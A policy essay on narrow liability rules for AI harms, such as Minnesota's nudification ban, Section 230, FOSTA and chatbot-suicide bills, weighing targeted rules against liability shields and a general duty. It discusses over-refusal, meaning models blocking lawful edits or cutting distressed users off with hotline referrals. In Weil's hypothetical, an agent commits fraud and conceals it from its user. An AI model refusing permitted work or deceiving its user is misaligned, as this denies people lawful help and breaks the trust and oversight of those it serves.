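# Unintended Consequences of Narrow Liability Carve-Outs for Specific AI Harms

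## What a narrow liability rule is, and how it reaches AI companies

On August 1, 2026, a Minnesota law took effect that lets the state seek up to $500,000 from the owner of an image generator each time someone uses it to make a realistic fake nude of a real person. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, responded by restricting photo editing for Minnesota users of its Grok image tool. The company says its moderation of photo-editing requests from the state rose by over 10 percent, according to Ticong (2026) in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*. A federal appeals court put the law on hold on October 2 while xAI pursues its claim that the ban restricts free speech, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

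Liability is the legal duty to answer for a harm, usually by paying for it. A narrow liability rule makes a company answerable for one named kind of harm and leaves the law on other harms unchanged. Minnesota's law does this for nudification, the use of AI to turn a real person's picture into a realistic nude or sexual image. If xAI's chatbot Grok libels someone or gives bad medical advice, the general law still applies. Other legislatures have singled out sex trafficking on websites and chatbot conversations about suicide. Such rules tend to be popular. Minnesota legislators passed theirs by 197 votes to 1, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). Few people dispute that the harms are real, but there is disagreement over what else the rules do, such as blocking lawful material or pushing the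 harm somewhere else.

People often call these rules carve-outs. Strictly, a carve-out is an exception that removes legal immunity for one kind of harm, whereas an exemption leaves a product or company outside a liability rule. In American internet law, the immunity nearly always comes from a single statute, and doubt about what that statute covers has considerably shaped the AI rules.

### Section 230: hosting and creating

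Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, shields online services from most liability for what their users post. The year before, a New York court had ruled that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable as the publisher of a user's defamatory message, partly because Prodigy moderated its boards. Congress wanted services to moderate more, but the ruling gave them a reason to stop. The statute's central provision bars treating anyone who provides or uses an online service as the "publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider." A second provision protects good-faith decisions to remove objectionable material.

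The protected group includes social networks, web hosts, domain registrars and individuals who repost someone else's message. In the standard example, given by the libertarian magazine Reason, a person who defames someone on Facebook is responsible for it, but Facebook's owner, Meta, is not.

This protection covers only material that someone else supplied. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing information, so a company can host some items on a page and create others, as a newspaper's website does with readers' comments and its own articles. For mixed cases, courts commonly ask whether the company contributed materially to whatever makes the content unlawful. Providing a blank text box does not count as a material contribution. Requiring unlawful answers can, and in 2008 a federal appeals court denied a roommate-finding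 site protection for questions that made users state their sex and whether they had children, allegedly in breach of housing law.

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether platforms are protected from liability for what their algorithms recommend. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), an overview by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes two appeals rulings from 2019 that protected algorithms for suggesting users' posts and groups. In 2024 another appeals court, the Third Circuit, held that TikTok had no such protection when its algorithm showed a child a video of a "Blackout Challenge." Both approaches stand because federal appeals courts cover different regions and do not bind one another.

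Section 230 has also had exceptions from the start. It never shielded websites from federal criminal law or intellectual property law, so federal prosecutors could always charge a website's owners and a record label could always sue over pirated songs. In 2018 Congress added a carve-out through FOSTA, also called FOSTA-SESTA, which removed part of websites' protection in sex trafficking cases and created a related crime.

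### Text and images that a model generates

A chatbot's reply fits the 1996 wording badly. The user supplies a prompt, the training data came from millions of other people, and the company's model produces a sentence that none of them wrote. In a 2023 Supreme Court argument quoted by GZERO Media, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI output goes beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content" and so falls outside the shield. Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote the statute, have taken the same view. But neither a justice's remark during argument nor a legislator's later opinion binds a court.

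An article in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, draws on the law professor Eugene Volokh to reject the argument that a model deserves protection because it only rearranges other people's words. People also build their sentences from words they have met before, and this has never excused them from libel. A better argument for protection is that if a model treats every prompt in the same neutral way, the user arguably chooses the content. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that he expected courts to keep extending Section 230 as far as they could, and noted that some had already excused companies whose algorithms were "content neutral."

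On March 24, 2026, a federal judge in Northern California issued two decisions that come close to a controlled comparison. Both concerned scam advertisements on Facebook that drew people into buying Chinese penny stocks. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Facebook's algorithms had amplified the ads. Section 230 defeated that claim because the scammers alone had chosen the false content. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's advertising tools had used AI to generate some of the text and images, and the Section 230 defense failed. The judge accepted that the scammers had inspired the wording, "but that language is still the creation of Meta." *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, offers a broad reading of *Bouck*, under which Section 230 does not protect anything new that a model produces, as opposed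 to material it repeats verbatim.

That reading may prove right, but *Bouck* is weak support for it. The trial judge was deciding only whether a complaint could go forward, and at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) reports only that courts have grown more reluctant to apply the shield early in a case where AI tools allegedly contributed to unlawful content. Nor does using AI by itself forfeit protection. According to Crowell & Moring, the same California court held in 2024 that a platform keeps its immunity when it uses AI to moderate posts. Their August 2026 overview still treats the status of generated output as a question of first impression, meaning that no controlling precedent exists.

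The dispute over Grok may supply one. Swift (2026) raised the possibility in January in *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI*, but doubted that this controversy would force an answer. Since then, women whom Grok users depicted in sexual situations have brought a proposed class action in California. The judge has declined to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

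In these cases, each side's First Amendment argument can weaken its position on Section 230. To defeat xAI's free-speech claim, Minnesota's lawyers argue that Grok's image generator is merely a tool and that its users make the images. The state's brief, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), quotes xAI's own complaint in support. But a court that accepted this argument would be close to treating the images as information from "another" provider, which is what Section 230 protects. For AI companies, the more firmly they claim a model's output as their own speech, the harder it becomes to argue that they only host it.

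### Why AI rules create new duties

A carve-out removes part of an existing immunity, and it is still uncertain whether AI companies have one. Congress could settle the question. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill that would have denied AI companies immunity for generated content, but Senator Ted Cruz objected and the Senate did not pass it, according to Fortune. State legislatures cannot amend Section 230, a federal statute that overrides conflicting state laws.

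That makes state rules for hosts risky. A federal judge struck down California's election deepfake law, AB 2655, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*. The challengers had argued that the law violated the First Amendment and that it conflicted with Section 230 by treating platforms as publishers of their users' content. Another judge threw out the Section 230 argument when X, Musk's social network, used it against Minnesota's election deepfake law, MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports. A state that wants to reach AI companies does better to regulate their own conduct, such as what their tools may do or what their chatbots must say. Minnesota's nudification law, published by the Minnesota Legislature as *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, does this and adds a clause leaving Section 230 unchanged.

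Removing immunity would often not be enough, because immunity is only a defense and a plaintiff who overcomes it still needs a valid claim. In June 2026, the judge in *Bouck* dismissed the case on this ground. He reasoned that if Meta had helped to write the ads, the suit was about false statements that induced people to buy securities, and a federal statute bars such suits under state law. Another judge in the same court followed him in two related cases in July. A new right to sue gives victims a claim designed for their injury, so they don't have to find an existing one that fits.

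Existing law may reach further than legislators assume. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son, who had used it heavily, died by suicide. One of her claims was for product liability, the body of law that makes the manufacturer of a defective car or drug pay for injuries. Courts have usually refused to apply it to ideas and words, such as those in a book. In May 2025 a federal trial court in Florida let the claim proceed. It held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. Minnesota's lawyers now cite the decision to argue that the law may regulate an AI tool by its function.

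*Garcia* has limits as a precedent. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 in its motion to dismiss, so the court did not decide whether Section 230 applied. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court could review the ruling. Still, if other courts adopt the reasoning in *Garcia*, AI companies will owe a duty of safe design that covers many harms, and a narrow rule will add to general liability instead of filling a gap in it.

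### The six elements of a rule

Two laws against the same harm can put very different pressure on a company, depending on the harm each law names, who it covers, the mental state it requires, the defenses it allows, the penalty it sets, and who can enforce it.

Of these, the required mental state probably affects a company's behavior most. Under strict liability, a company is liable regardless of what it knew, intended or did to prevent the harm. Under a knowledge standard, it is liable only if it knew, or should have known, of the harm. Some rules require intent.

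Defenses can include a safe harbor, which shields a company from liability if it takes specified steps. Copyright law has had one since 1998, called notice and takedown, under which a host that promptly removes material after a proper complaint can avoid damages. The Take It Down Act requires a similar procedure for intimate images. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* notes that platforms have had to comply since May 19, 2026.

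Who can enforce a liability rule affects which cases are brought. An attorney general has a limited staff and picks cases, whereas a private right to sue lets every injured person and their lawyer decide whether to bring one.

The table shows the four laws as their legislatures enacted them.

| Element | FOSTA (US, 2018) | Take It Down Act (US, 2025) | SB 243 (California, 2025) | HF 1606 (Minnesota, 2026) |
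|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm named | Sex trafficking; promotion of prostitution | Intimate images, real or AI-made, published without consent | Companion-chatbot content on suicide and self-harm; some risks to minors | Realistic fake intimate images of identifiable people |
| Who is covered | Online services and those who run them | People who publish the images; platforms for user posts | Operators of companion chatbots | Owners of any site, app or program that makes the images; its advertisers |
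| Mental state | Intent, for the basic new crime; knowledge, for trafficking claims | Knowledge, for publishers; for platforms, a valid notice starts a 48-hour deadline | None stated for the suicide protocol; knowledge of age, for duties to minors | None stated |
| Defenses | Prostitution is legal in the place targeted | No liability for platforms' good-faith removals | No safe harbor; customer-service bots and some others fall outside | Exemption for tools that require the user's own technical skill |
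| Penalty | Up to 10 years in prison, or 25 in aggravated cases; damages | Up to 2 years in prison, or 3 if the image shows a minor; civil penalties for platforms | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater; court orders | Up to $500,000 per access, download or use; up to triple damages; punitive damages |
| Who can enforce | Federal and state prosecutors; state attorneys general; victims | Federal prosecutors; Federal Trade Commission | Anyone whom a violation injures | State attorney general; people depicted |

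Minnesota's HF 1606 imposes a very large penalty without specifying a mental state or giving credit for precautions. xAI's terms of service already prohibited nudification, and the company says it suspends users who break them, according to Fortune (2026). Those facts might decide a case under a rule with a safe harbor for reasonable safeguards, but nothing in Minnesota's text makes them a defense. The Take It Down Act has a different imbalance, because a platform risks a penalty for wrongly keeping an unlawful picture but owes nothing for wrongly removing a lawful one in good faith.

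### Collateral censorship and its side effects

Such an imbalance can produce what legal scholars call collateral censorship. As the Yale law professor Jack Balkin described it in 1999, this occurs when the state holds one private party liable for another's speech and the first party can block the second. The intermediary bears the legal cost of leaving speech up, while most of the benefit goes to the speaker and the audience. The intermediary earns perhaps a fraction of a cent in advertising.

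A little algebra makes the problem clearer. Let *b* be what a company earns from one item, *p* the probability that the item leads to a successful claim, *L* the cost of losing that claim, and *c* the expected cost of legal defense. A company that cares only about money keeps the item if

*b* > *pL* + *c*.

This calculation leaves out *v*, the item's value to everyone else. So the company removes any item for which *b* < *pL* + *c* < *b* + *v*, even though the item's total value exceeds its legal risk.

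Suppose a photo edit earns one cent and a violation costs Minnesota's maximum penalty of $500,000. Even with no legal fees, refusing the edit is cheaper once the chance of a penalty exceeds one in 50 million. This overstates the pressure, because actual penalties could be far smaller and a company that refuses too often loses customers. The example still shows why even a very accurate filter may not reassure a company's lawyers.

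The term *c* matters because even a winning defense costs money. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it Section 230 immunity. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Cope (2026) argues in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services will now have to fight long and costly suits before they can get them dismissed. The prospect of such a suit may be enough to determine what a small website leaves up, whether or not the claim has merit.

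The theory fits AI companies less exactly. A developer's own model makes the disputed content, and subscribers whose requests are repeatedly refused can cancel, so a developer may lose more by refusing a request than a social network loses by removing a post. But a single request is still worth very little compared with the cost of a lawsuit.

Platforms engage in collateral censorship when they take down lawful content, or close a lawful service, to avoid liability. Craigslist, the classified-ads site, closed its entire US personals section in March 2018, within days of Congress passing FOSTA.

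The AI counterpart is over-refusal, in which a model declines a lawful and harmless request. For example, a Minnesotan might ask Grok to brighten the sky in a beach photo, and the filter might refuse because it detects bare skin. The law permits that edit, which exposes nothing new. However, Reason's *Minnesota’s nudification ban could punish people over parodies and stripped-down selfies* (2026) reads the ban as covering a request to put oneself in a bikini, since Minnesota's definition of an intimate part includes the inner thigh. If that reading is correct, refusing that request complies with the law, and the complaint is about the breadth of the statute. xAI's figure of 10 percent more moderation does not separate these two kinds of refusal from each other or from the blocking of real abuse.

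Displacement happens when people move a harmful activity to another service, place or method instead of stopping. If Grok blocks a request for a fake nude, the user might make the same image on a home computer with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, alter and run outside the developer's control.

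## Three views: one harm at a time, less liability, or one general duty

Lawmakers who take over-refusal and displacement seriously could reach different conclusions. They could write a targeted rule for each of a few grave harms and accept these side effects. They could reduce liability, on the theory that companies that fear it avoid whole subjects. Or they could widen liability into one general duty, so that nobody has to list the harms in advance.

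Few people hold any of these views in pure form. Senator Josh Hawley, for instance, has sponsored both a targeted bill on companion chatbots and a bill that would apply product liability to AI in general.

### Targeted rules

Sponsors of narrow liability rules rarely set out a theory of liability, but their statements add up to an argument:

1. Some harms are grave, and a legislature can define them without catching much that anyone values.
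2. Victims of these harms often have no workable remedy under existing law.
3. Legislators who disagree about AI in general can agree about these harms, so help can come soon.
4. A rule that names one harm leaves all other uses of the technology as they were.

Therefore, legislatures should make companies liable for such harms one at a time, without waiting for a general settlement on AI.

Jess Hanson, who sponsored Minnesota's ban in the state House, calls nudification "simply an indefensible tool of AI." Her statement, *Rep. Jess Hanson blasts Elon Musk’s challenge of Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota House of Representatives, 2026), describes school bullies who use it to humiliate classmates and abusers who use it to intimidate. She says she looks forward to hearing Musk explain its redeeming qualities to the public while Attorney General Keith Ellison defends the law in court.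 Behind the taunt is a real argument that collateral censorship does damage only when the blocked material has value to somebody, and a realistic fake nude made without the person's consent arguably has none.

Backers of the GUARD Act, a federal bill that Hawley introduced in October 2025, argue along similar lines about children. As introduced, the bill would ban AI companions for minors, require AI companions to tell all users that they are not human, and create crimes for companies that knowingly offer minors companions that produce sexual content. Hawley says that Congress has "a moral duty to enact bright-line rules" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*, 2025). A bright-line rule depends on a fact that a company can check, such as a user's age, so the company can know beforehand whether it complies.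 Stefan Turkheimer of RAINN, a national organization against sexual violence, supported the bill at the same event, saying that chatbots mimic affection, manipulate children and leave them vulnerable to predators. He said the bill would make companies put children's safety ahead of profit.

The history of FOSTA best supports the claim about missing remedies. In a February 2026 paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, David Inserra explains why Congress passed the law, which he opposes. Backpage, a classified-ads site, ran an adult section that often advertised trafficked people, some of them children, and the company edited ads to hide what was illegal about them. Courts at first held that Section 230 protected Backpage, and some judges expressed regret that they could not hold it accountable. Early prosecutions also failed. Later rulings found that the company had lost its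 protection by rewriting the ads, and prosecutors won money-laundering convictions against its owners in 2023. Inserra argues that this shows Congress did not need FOSTA. A supporter could answer that the convictions came five years after Congress acted, and that imprisoning a website's owner does not compensate victims.

People harmed by AI may face a different kind of gap, which the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan calls the "remedial black-hole problem" in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. Negligence law makes people pay for injuries they cause by failing to take reasonable care, but it covers purely emotional or economic injury only in narrow circumstances. Suppose a careless developer releases a chatbot that foreseeably holds sexualized conversations with a child, who suffers severe distress. Ramakrishnan argues that the child has no negligence claim under current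 doctrine. A person humiliated by a fake nude could meet the same obstacle if she sued the tool's maker for negligence, and a statute written for her injury would remove it. Ramakrishnan would rather have courts repair the general law, which makes his support for this premise more useful to those who favor narrow statutes.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act by 22 votes to 0 in April 2026, according to Roll Call. In the same session, senators narrowed the bill so that its age checks would apply only to companion chatbots, and a company would no longer commit a crime merely by offering a chatbot that might hold a sexual conversation with a minor. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had objected that the original text could impose age checks on nearly every public chatbot. When a bill's wording is specific, critics can point to particular problems and legislators can fix them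 before the law takes effect, whereas a phrase such as "reasonable care" gives critics much less to correct.

Critics who want less liability reply that a harm can be easy to define but hard to recognize among millions of requests. Inserra argues that companies, to be safe, will remove the much larger gray area of indirect, academic, satirical or critical discussion around any prohibited material. If so, Hanson can be right that nonconsensual fake nudes are worthless and still underestimate the downside of banning them, because companies will also block pictures that merely resemble them.

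Supporters of a general duty object instead that the list of harms is always too short. The *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model bill from the consumer group EPIC, covers users of all ages because chatbots have harmed adults as well as children. *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, from Public Knowledge, another consumer group, similarly argues that under the GUARD Act as introduced, a company that kept children out could go on offering everyone else an unsafe product.

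Adults keep whatever claims they had before the narrow rule passed, so this second complaint establishes only that the rule is incomplete. To show that the rule does damage, a critic also has to argue that it uses up something scarce, such as a legislature's willingness to act or a company's safety budget.

### Less liability

The best-developed argument for less liability concerns suicide. Jess Miers, who teaches law at the University of Akron, and Ray Yeh, a student there, make it in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, an April 2026 essay for the news outlet Transformer. They begin with why people confide in chatbots. Nearly half of Americans with a known mental health condition never seek help, they write. Stigma deters some, and others fear that a crisis line will send the police. In fields like aviation, getting treatment can endanger a person's certification.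 A chatbot is available at any hour, and for now the companies generally do not contact law enforcement about what users tell it. Miers and Yeh cite a study of more than 1,000 users of the Replika chatbot, 30 of whom said it had helped them avoid suicide. These are self-reports, but the argument requires only that some of these conversations do good.

From there the argument goes:

1. Chatbots help many distressed people who would not seek help elsewhere.
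2. A company cannot reliably foresee which conversation will end in harm, and it cannot prevent every suicide.
3. If a death can make the company liable for the conversation, its safest course is to recite a hotline number or end the chat, even when this leaves the user worse off.
4. The same fear discourages the company from developing better responses, because some users will harm themselves however good the responses become.

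Therefore, lawmakers should reduce the liability and encourage the improvement directly.

The third premise implies a result worse than excess caution. Miers and Yeh say that for a person who already knows about 988, the US crisis line, being sent there at the first mention of distress can bring on shame and deepen hopelessness. They contrast this with Question, Persuade, Refer, a suicide-prevention method that builds trust and encourages open conversation before offering a referral. A company that cared only about its legal exposure would skip to the referral, even when talking first would be better for the user.

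The fourth premise is less obvious, but early internet law suggests why a company that fears lawsuits might not invest heavily in detecting suicidal users. Inserra recounts that in 1991 a federal court excused the online service CompuServe from liability for a defamatory newsletter because the company neither knew nor had reason to know what the newsletter said. That gave other services a reason not to check what they carried. Similarly, a chatbot company that builds a sensitive detector creates a record that it knew a particular user was in danger. If its response then fails, the plaintiff's lawyer has better evidence than if the company had never looked.

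Miers and Yeh ask lawmakers to consider liability shields "akin to those in Section 230," alongside public funding for tools that identify suicide risk. They do not specify the shields' terms. A shield modeled on Section 230's protection for good-faith removals might cover a company that intervened badly in a conversation, while one modeled on the statute's central provision would go much further and protect the company from liability for what its chatbot said, even if it encouraged a suicide. Miers told Reason that it is "hard to justify holding companies liable when they've implemented reasonable safeguards" and a user deliberately gets around them. That argument would support only a conditional shield, close to ordinary negligence law, which already gives a defense to companies that took reasonable care.

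In a follow-up, *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots*, Miers (2026) turns to causation, writing that users in the current lawsuits showed warning signs before they used a chatbot. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose family sued OpenAI after his death, had reportedly sought help before he turned to ChatGPT. Miers asks what the company should have done differently when a user indicated suicidal intent, if the chatbot is still to blame. Without an answer, a legislature will find it hard to write a good rule, and a jury will find it hard to apply a general one.

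Other writers defend light liability for reasons that have little to do with suicide. *Generative AI Is Doomed*, by the law professor Eric Goldman (2024), argues that light regulation let the internet flourish in the 1990s and that the push for strong regulation will stifle generative AI. Inserra thinks AI may need legal protections beyond Section 230, partly because lawsuits are expensive. He says it costs roughly $15,000 to $40,000 to get a case dismissed at the outset, while gathering evidence and going to trial can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. He thinks a law aimed at large companies may protect them from competitors, because start-ups can't pay these costs repeatedly as Meta can.

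FIRE, a free-speech organization, bases *The case for treating adults as adults* on users' freedom. It argues that if lawsuits by distressed adults succeed, companies will have to remove anything that might upset their most vulnerable customers, and every adult will in effect be "on suicide watch." It adds that American courts have long refused to hold speakers liable for the psychological effect of what they say on people who choose to listen, as with rap lyrics or televised violence.

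Public Knowledge shares many of Miers and Yeh's objections to current bills but rejects a liability shield. It opposes broad age restrictions because they would keep young people from the educational and expressive uses of chatbots, and it doubts that victims need new statutes when existing product liability law may already cover them. Public Knowledge's *Sorry Sydney* argues that immunity would leave the rest of society to pay for a barely tested technology while companies kept the profits. The group would hold deployers, the companies that offer a chatbot to the public, accountable for harm to any user, but not developers whose models someone else had altered. This position is closer to a general duty than to Miers and Yeh's view.

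Defenders of targeted rules can answer Miers and Yeh by changing what triggers liability. The essay describes a regime in which liability attaches to "any conversation later linked to harm." That description fits the wrongful-death suits families have brought under general law better than it fits California's SB 243, because an operator can comply with SB 243 by following the required suicide protocol, without foreseeing which user will die. Miers and Yeh could reply that this protocol may itself be the blunt hotline referral they object to. That is a fair objection to what the rule requires, but it no longer depends on operators fearing an unpredictable verdict.

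Supporters of a general duty worry that a liability shield, once granted, will be hard to undo. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, made this case to a Senate committee in March 2026. In *Learning From Section 230*, Carson notes that only 16 percent of Americans had internet access in 1996, when Congress gave online platforms immunity for what their users post. He argues that the immunity kept courts from working out better rules case by case, and that amending it proved nearly impossible once the industry had grown. Under a shield, the injured person's family usually bears the cost of the injury. Carson would make protection conditional, for example through safe harbors for companies that pass an outside review.

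### One general duty

*The Case for AI Liability* (2025), by the law professor Gabriel Weil, describes a harm that rules on nudification and companion chatbots would both miss. A user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent works out that the easiest method is to send fraudulent emails and steal strangers' identities, and it hides this from the user. Weil says that under current Rhode Island law, the victims would have to identify a specific precaution that the developer failed to take and that would have prevented the theft, and they might not be able to.

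The argument for a general duty starts from cases like this:

1. A general-purpose model can cause harms that no legislature has thought to list.
2. A company that answers only for listed harms has little reason to spend money on preventing the rest.
3. The company knows its own system best, and can often reduce the danger more cheaply than its users, its victims or a regulator.
4. Courts can apply one broad duty to each new harm as it arises, so lawmakers do not have to predict it.

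Therefore, AI companies should owe a duty that covers every kind of harm, whether or not anyone has named it in a statute.

People who accept this conclusion disagree about which general duty to adopt. Ramakrishnan defends negligence. He argues that the same model can act as a speaker, a tool or an agent, so legal categories designed for one of these roles will fit it badly. Negligence also covers carelessness that involves no sale, such as failing to secure a model against theft or using a dangerous one inside the company. And it lets a court consider a model's benefits to people other than the company and its customers. Stricter rules tend to leave those benefits out, which might lead a developer to withhold a model that would help many people because a few could do harm with it.

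He proposes two changes. First, courts should recognize a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. This would close the gap for emotional and economic injuries. Second, when a model has plainly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a minor to commit suicide, the family should be able to reach a jury without further proof that the developer was careless.

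Weil thinks a negligence rule would still be too weak. When the driver of an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court considers whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, checking whether a company followed established safety practices but not whether it should have built that kind of system. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm whether or not it followed those practices, so it has a reason to look for precautions that a court would not have thought to require.

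He helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that applies this idea. The bill would make a developer liable when its system does something that would be a civil wrong if a human did it, as long as neither the user nor any company that modified the system intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. Some wrongs, such as fraud, require a state of mind, and many people doubt that software has one. The bill would let a judge or jury presume from the system's conduct the same state of mind they would infer in a person who behaved that way, and the developer could try to rebut the presumption.

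Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, prefers product liability. Most courts now judge a product's design by weighing its risks against its benefits, which brings product liability close to negligence, though lawyers often call it strict. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) values it partly for the information it produces. After regulators approve a drug based on clinical trials, new hazards appear when a larger and more varied population takes it. Lawsuits help to uncover those hazards and press the manufacturer to update its warnings. She suggests that AI developers need the same pressure while regulators are still learning what to require. Her approach could also reach harms that legislators have singled out. She writes that the maker of an image generator may have a duty to warn or to build in safeguards if it learns that people are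 retraining the generator on child sexual abuse material.

Sharkey's more recent work makes her harder to place in this camp. In *Untangling AI Liability*, a 2026 article, Abraham and Sharkey argue that the best rules for AI will be diverse. Some uses or harms would fall under negligence, others under product liability or strict liability, and others under rules that legislatures write for them. This view is compatible with covering every serious harm, but it also allows for a statute on fake nudes.

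The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in Congress in 2025, takes this approach. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people, individually or as a group, and federal and state attorneys general sue in federal court. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a summary from the sponsors, stresses that the bill lets companies decide how to make their products safe. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compares this to parents' ability to sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures their child. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has published a model bill that goes further and would impose strict liability on developers of the most advanced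 AI models.

Public Knowledge objects that the AI LEAD Act would expose small teams that release open-weight models to lawsuits over uses they cannot control. The sponsors' section-by-section summary partly answers this by saying that anyone who substantially modifies a system, or intentionally misuses it, would take on a developer's liability. But the original team could still be sued over defects in its own design, and would have to pay for its defense even if it won.

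Opponents of liability object more broadly that nobody knows what "reasonable" means until a jury decides, and by then the harm has happened. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, calls duties of care to protect minors vague and predicts that services will overcorrect by restricting helpful material on mental health, eating disorders and sexuality. The Hyperdimensional newsletter's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* observes that lawyers have struggled to build negligence cases against software developers because the applicable standard of care is hard to identify. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, adds in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* that courts may lack the expertise to set that standard consistently. If Miers and Yeh are right about how companies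 respond to uncertain liability for suicide, a general duty would produce the same avoidance across many more subjects.

Weil responds that uncertainty makes liability more attractive. A regulator has to estimate a danger in advance, and experts disagree sharply about the dangers of AI. Damages depend on injuries people have suffered, so a company whose product turns out to be harmless pays little. This argument works better for strict liability than for negligence, because under strict liability a court does not have to decide what precautions were reasonable. The argument is also less reassuring to a company that expects expensive suits over injuries it did not cause.

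The best reply from supporters of targeted rules is that a general duty leaves the victim with too much to prove. She must show that the law recognizes her injury, that the company was careless or its design defective, and that this caused her harm. A statute can resolve some of those questions for everyone. By proposing repairs, Ramakrishnan in effect admits that the general law does not yet resolve them, and courts can adopt those repairs only when suitable cases arise. Even then the parties may settle, as they did in *Garcia*.

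Ramakrishnan also concedes that liability may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, since what they find could help a plaintiff. He therefore wants regulation before release as well as lawsuits afterwards. Narrow rules may discourage the same work, at least for the harm that each one names. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) disputes an earlier article in which Ramakrishnan and two co-authors gave tort law a mostly gap-filling role.

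A legislature can pass targeted rules and keep a general duty as well, so the choice between them is less stark than the argument about incentives suggests. The AI LEAD Act would displace state laws only where they conflict with it, and would let states adopt stronger protections. The model bills from EPIC and the Future of Life Institute both add to negligence and product liability law. The worry that companies will attend only to listed harms is strongest where the general law is weak, or where a legislature passes a narrow rule and takes no further action.

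### Questions that evidence could answer

Some of this disagreement concerns values. FIRE would presumably object to supervising adults' conversations even if the supervision saved lives, and no measurement will settle how much weight that objection deserves. Most of the premises, though, are predictions about what companies, users and courts will do, and they could turn out to be wrong:

1. **When a law names one harm, how much lawful material do companies remove or refuse along with it?** The sponsors of targeted rules need this amount to be small. Inserra predicts that it will be large.
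2. **Does the named harm become rarer overall, or do the people responsible switch to another service or tool?** A fall on one website is not enough to answer this.
3. **After a company becomes liable for one harm, does it put less work into preventing others?** Weil's argument implies that a narrow rule will do little for unlisted harms. A stronger claim, which needs its own evidence, is that the rule takes away safety work that the company would otherwise have done.
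4. **Do companies with a liability shield improve their handling of dangerous conversations faster than companies without one?** Miers and Yeh expect that they would. Carson's account of Section 230 suggests the reverse.
5. **How many victims win compensation under general law, and how long do they wait, compared with victims who have a statute of their own?** If general law already works well, the case for targeted rules loses much of its urgency. If victims rarely win under the new statutes either, it loses even more.
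6. **When two laws address the same harm, does a knowledge standard or a safe harbor reduce the blocking of lawful material, and does it also weaken protection for victims?** If good drafting can achieve the first without the second, many of the objections to narrow rules are really objections to particular statutes.

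## Do platforms remove more than a narrow rule requires?

Inserra's prediction that companies will clear out a wide gray area depends on an incentive, and a little arithmetic shows how strong that incentive could be. Suppose a platform earns *b* from an item that turns out to be lawful and loses *L* on one that turns out to be unlawful. If *p* is the chance that the item is unlawful, keeping it earns (1 − *p*)*b* − *pL* on average, while removing it earns nothing. The platform therefore keeps the item only if

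*p* < *b* / (*b* + *L*).

This is the earlier collateral censorship condition without the legal fees, except that *p* is now the chance that the item is unlawful, whether or not anyone acts on it. The Take It Down Act carries a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), which enforces the Act against platforms. At that maximum, the cutoff for an item that earns one cent is about 1 in 5 million, so on this calculation a moderator who is 99.99 percent sure that a picture is lawful should still take it down.

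Platforms keep plenty of material riskier than that cutoff, partly because most violations never lead to a penalty. Let *q* be the chance that a violation is penalized, so the expected loss is *qL*. If regulators penalize one violation in 10,000, the expected loss falls to about $5.31 and the cutoff rises ten-thousandfold, to about 0.2 percent. Even then, the platform would remove an item with a 99.5 percent chance of being lawful.

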